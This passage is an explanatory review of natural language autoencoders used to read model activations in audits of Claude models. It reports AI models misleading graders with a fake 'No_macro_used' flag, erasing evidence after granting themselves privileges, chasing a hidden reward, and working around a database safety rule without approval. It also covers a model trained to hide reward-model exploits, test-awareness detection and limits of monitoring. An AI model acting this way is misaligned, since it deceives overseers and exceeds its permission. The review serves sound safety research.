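One way to check an explanation is to change the state it describes and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the carrot couplet, by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and steering with the difference between the two reconstructions:

Δ = reconstruction of edited text − reconstruction of original text

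Any error that the two reconstructions share cancels out. The researchers then added the difference to the target's real activation, h:

h′ = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the length of h. When the change was made only at the line break, an α of 0.5 was enough to stop Opus 4.6 from ending on "rabbit", but only about half the completions followed the edit.

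So the activation at the line break affects a word the model writes several tokens later, as a plan would, unless the vector simply pushes the model to write about mice. Adding the same vector after a line that calls for a very different rhyme would help show whether it does.

A second experiment avoids this problem. It follows up a finding from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the instructions for a training task prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and began its script with a line that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned one. Bazzani and Mossing describe a similar case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt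 to avoid detection. In both cases, the transcript shows what the model did, but its motive is harder to establish.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning about graders in Opus 4.6, using a much simpler task. They asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the explanations of its activations did. The explanations also suggested that the model suspected a test.

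The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the token at the end of the tag around the formula. They averaged the difference over five explanations and added it at that token only. Opus 4.6 became much more likely to give an odd number, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit didn't introduce the word "odd" or any number, so it can't have worked just by making those words more likely.

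Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The added vector contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. That would show that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The comparison with and without the formula had already shown that the formula changed the answer. The steering adds evidence about where the model stores this information and evidence that "reward" is a fair word for it. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and on the size of the reward, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

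Šekrst and Geld propose making such edits a routine check. An auditor would rewrite one statement about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support that statement. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the statement predicts.

### Replies in Russian and a wrong tool result

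Two cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 have better independent evidence. Both first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the new model's abilities and safety. The *System Card* calls the verbalizer an "activation oracle", although this one wrote free descriptions instead of answering questions.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, an unhappy user wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room while they were up at 3 a.m. drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" doesn't seem to have caused this, because the verbalizer was already describing the text as Russian at the word "next", before vodka was mentioned, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active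 at "next", so the connection to Russian wasn't just an error in the verbalizer's output.

Anthropic then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to represent the user as someone whose real language was the one it switched to. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they searched for such examples and found them. This is strong evidence because the search did not use the verbalizer, though the most direct test of the cause would be to train without those examples and see whether the switching stops.

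In the other case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Features related to deception were active, raising the suspicion that it was deliberately misrepresenting the result. An *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, suggested a more innocent cause. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and when it answered, it drew more heavily on that stored result than on the tool's.

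The explanations were consistent with this account. Deception appeared in them only at the misreported answer, not before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. When researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?", which also suggests that it had registered that something was wrong.

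The two publications present the same evidence in different orders. In the February system card, the graph reveals the stored answer, and the verbalizer then supports the point about deception. In the May paper, the explanations suggest the stored answer and the graph confirms it, as an example of using NLAs to generate hypotheses. The February account gives less reason to think that the auditors needed the verbalizer to find the cause. Someone who read only the phrase "a deceptive response" in an explanation could also have drawn the wrong conclusion.

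A third case from the same audit is harder to interpret. Researchers gave the model a prompt in the format of a well-known experiment, published in December 2024, featuring a fictional company called Jones Foods. The model's reply didn't mention the experiment, but the verbalizer mentioned both Jones Foods and December 2024. These details are too specific to be lucky guesses, but the verbalizer may have recognized only the format from the activation and supplied the name from its own memory. It had started as an early version of Opus 4.6, and an early version sometimes brought up Jones Foods when given such prompts. The verbalizers Li and colleagues tested seem to have filled in details about invented people in the same way.

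### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model knows it is being tested, because the model may then behave better than usual. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer who is going to have it replaced, after it learns that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning any suspicion that it was being tested, but an explanation of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

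To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test. Its verdicts agreed with two of the researchers' on 97 per cent of 186 explanations. A transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 explanations referred to a test.

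The measured rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never expressed awareness in writing. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's announcement of it.

| Transcripts | Share with signs of awareness in the explanations (%) |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26 |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16 |
| Ordinary sessions with Claude's coding tool | 4 (2 of 50) |
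| Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1 |

Both coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so it made some sense for the explanations to mention evaluations. The researchers treat 4 per cent as a rough level of background noise, but with only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. The counting rule also magnifies small errors. If one explanation in a thousand referred to a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The comparison with Claude.ai suggests the real error rate is lower than this, at least on ordinary conversations.

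The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the explanations showed that suspicion. The written suspicion took up a small part of a long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it, and even explanations of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines how to choose tokens, and also grades descriptions for signs of deception, obedience to planted instructions and awareness of a test.

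No one can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether its measured awareness of being tested changed when its belief should have changed. They compared evaluations with ordinary use. They also steered the model with a vector made by subtracting activations for a neutral prompt from activations for a prompt stating that the model was in a test. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more natural. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

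### A belief, or a prompt that looks artificial

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but doubt that this shows a belief. Tests also look different from ordinary use, with tidy formats, lettered options and convenient coincidences, such as an engineer whose affair comes to light just as he is about to replace the model. A state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks would track the same difference.

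Some of the explanations that counted as signs of awareness support this objection. One described the model as "thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions). A student practising with old exam papers also recognizes the style of the questions without believing that an exam is in progress. The steering results don't settle the matter either. The researchers made the vector from talk about tests, added it to the model and then found talk about tests in the explanations. This may mainly show that a verbalizer can read an added vector.

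To tell a belief from a response to appearances, researchers would need prompts on which the two come apart.

| Prompt | If the state is a belief | If it tracks appearance |
|---|---|---|
| A real request for help that quotes an exam question word for word | Low awareness | High awareness |
| A natural-looking request that the model has good reason to think is a test | High awareness | Low awareness |

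The rewritten prompts can't do this, because they changed both how the test looked and how likely it was to seem real. A belief should also respond to new information. If a convincing message explained that an odd-looking prompt came from a real customer, measured awareness should fall even though the prompt looked the same.

Another approach is to suppress a state and see whether the model's behavior changes. The online review *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the representations of being tested made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, so the state affects behavior, whatever it represents. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or checking for a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in real use as well as in tests. The review says it shouldn't be very difficult to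 find out which is right.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure and the belief move in the same direction. A rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. They prefer NLAs to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, because the question could prompt the model to work out something it hadn't considered at the time, and because the model might lie.

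### A contest to find a hidden aim

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a secret aim and test whether an auditor can find it. Because they know the aim, they can check the auditor's conclusion, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model. The model in this game was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in a reward model. Researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

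The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the target, and in different runs it also had an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search tool for the target's training data. To win, it had to discover that the target knew that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, not just find the habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
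|---|---|
| None | Success in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, against under 3 per cent without it |
| Data from every stage of training | A higher success rate |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented study | No benefit |

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of the three cases. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. In a typical successful run with the NLA, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and found explanations that described it as a known reward-model bias.

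The last row of the table shows that the results depended heavily on where agents searched. Agents with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. For agents that had the right data, the NLA was nearly a distraction. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, so it mainly helped by connecting them.

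The NLA's training texts didn't include the invented study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the target, which had learned about the study. If the verbalizer recognized one of the biases, it could have recalled the study from its own weights. This may not matter much to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, since a copy of the target is a reasonable place to look. It matters more for the claim that the explanations describe what was in a particular activation.

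The scoring also somewhat favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had added a rule to an earlier marking scheme to count evidence from the target's internal state. This was reasonable because the old scheme gave such evidence too little credit, but it favoured tools that provide this evidence, including the NLA. Even with the NLA, at least 85 per cent of the runs without training data failed. If each run had a 13 per cent chance of success and the runs were independent, ten runs would have about a 75 per cent chance of finding the answer at least once. But on a real model, nobody would have an answer key to identify the correct report.

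### Later audits

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs with newer models. Bazzani and Mossing describe them as common in pre-release audits, and mention that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. Anthropic (2026) reports in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware of overstepping as it does so.

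By July, a Claude model was doing much of the reading of translated activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated investigator that applied an NLA to transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning. It looked for places where the internal state seemed to conflict with the written reasoning or to contain more than the model had expressed. Claude then grouped the findings for people to review. The main themes included awareness of graders, of making things up, and of exceeding the user's request.

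In one example, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that it might count a receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The NLA explanations at those tokens contained phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", and the final report included both charges without noting the overlap. Readers can see the omission without using the NLA. It is consistent with the explanations, but also with the model forgetting to add the note.

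In another example, a safety rule stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the job back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. Explanations from just before the workaround suggested that the model believed the user had approved, though no one had. Anthropic treats the approval as something the model imagined. But verbalizers often invent things that people said, such as the request for rhymes in the explanation of the carrot couplet, so the approval may exist only in the explanation. A steering test could help, in which the auditor changes "the user approved" to "the user refused" and sees whether the model stops to ask.

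These findings don't show how common the behaviour is, because the investigator read mainly suspicious transcripts and had instructions to look for conflicts. Most of the transcripts also came from an early version of the model.

Bazzani and Mossing built a test for one of the themes, awareness of making things up. They gave Qwen3 8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records". Results varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs with the test, but they suggested a way to reduce the effort of reading long transcripts. Averaging the activations over a passage made the invention easier to detect, as long as the passage didn't extend beyond the invented part. It made secret words harder to detect, though, because they show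 up mainly at a few tokens.

Adding a short final phase of training reduced false statements in the explanations. In this phase, a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges.

It is less clear how often an NLA gives an auditor information that the transcript doesn't. Denamganaï argues that reading activations can help only with claims that the transcript doesn't settle. One kind of claim it often doesn't settle is whether a change to the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and others in which NLAs and several similar methods predicted this no better than a method that used only the transcript.

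The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, tested whether Opus 5 would continue sabotaging safety research, and it did so in 2 of 1,482 samples. The institute based these figures on the model's actions and written reasoning. It cautioned in the system card that it couldn't be confident the model would behave as well in real use, since models may recognize a test and act on that without writing it down.

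### Public claims about "thoughts"

Anthropic announced NLAs in *Turning Claude's thoughts into text*. The announcement says that activations encode Claude's thoughts, much as neural activity does in a brain, and that NLAs are a method that literally "does speak for itself". It also says that NLAs "revealed" that Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection. Anthropic later warns that explanations can be wrong, that errors about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text, and that it tries to confirm findings in other ways before fully trusting them.

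Šekrst and Geld contrast this with the more careful technical paper. They note that news outlets soon reported that NLAs reveal what AI models really think, and worry that a regulator who reads such reports will treat an explanation as testimony, or the absence of a suspicious explanation as proof of innocence. The second mistake would be serious because, in the blackmail test, the explanations of tokens right next to a written suspicion contained no sign of it.

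The paper's wording is sometimes careless. Its abstract refers to cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say", that it was in a test, while the body describes such beliefs as unobservable. The experiments support the narrower claim that explanations often contain information about a model's internal state that is missing from its written output, and that in a few cases changing the state in line with an edited explanation changes the model's behavior. The verbalizer composes these explanations in a style it learned from Claude's summaries, whereas the word "thoughts" suggests that the NLA copied out sentences already in the model.
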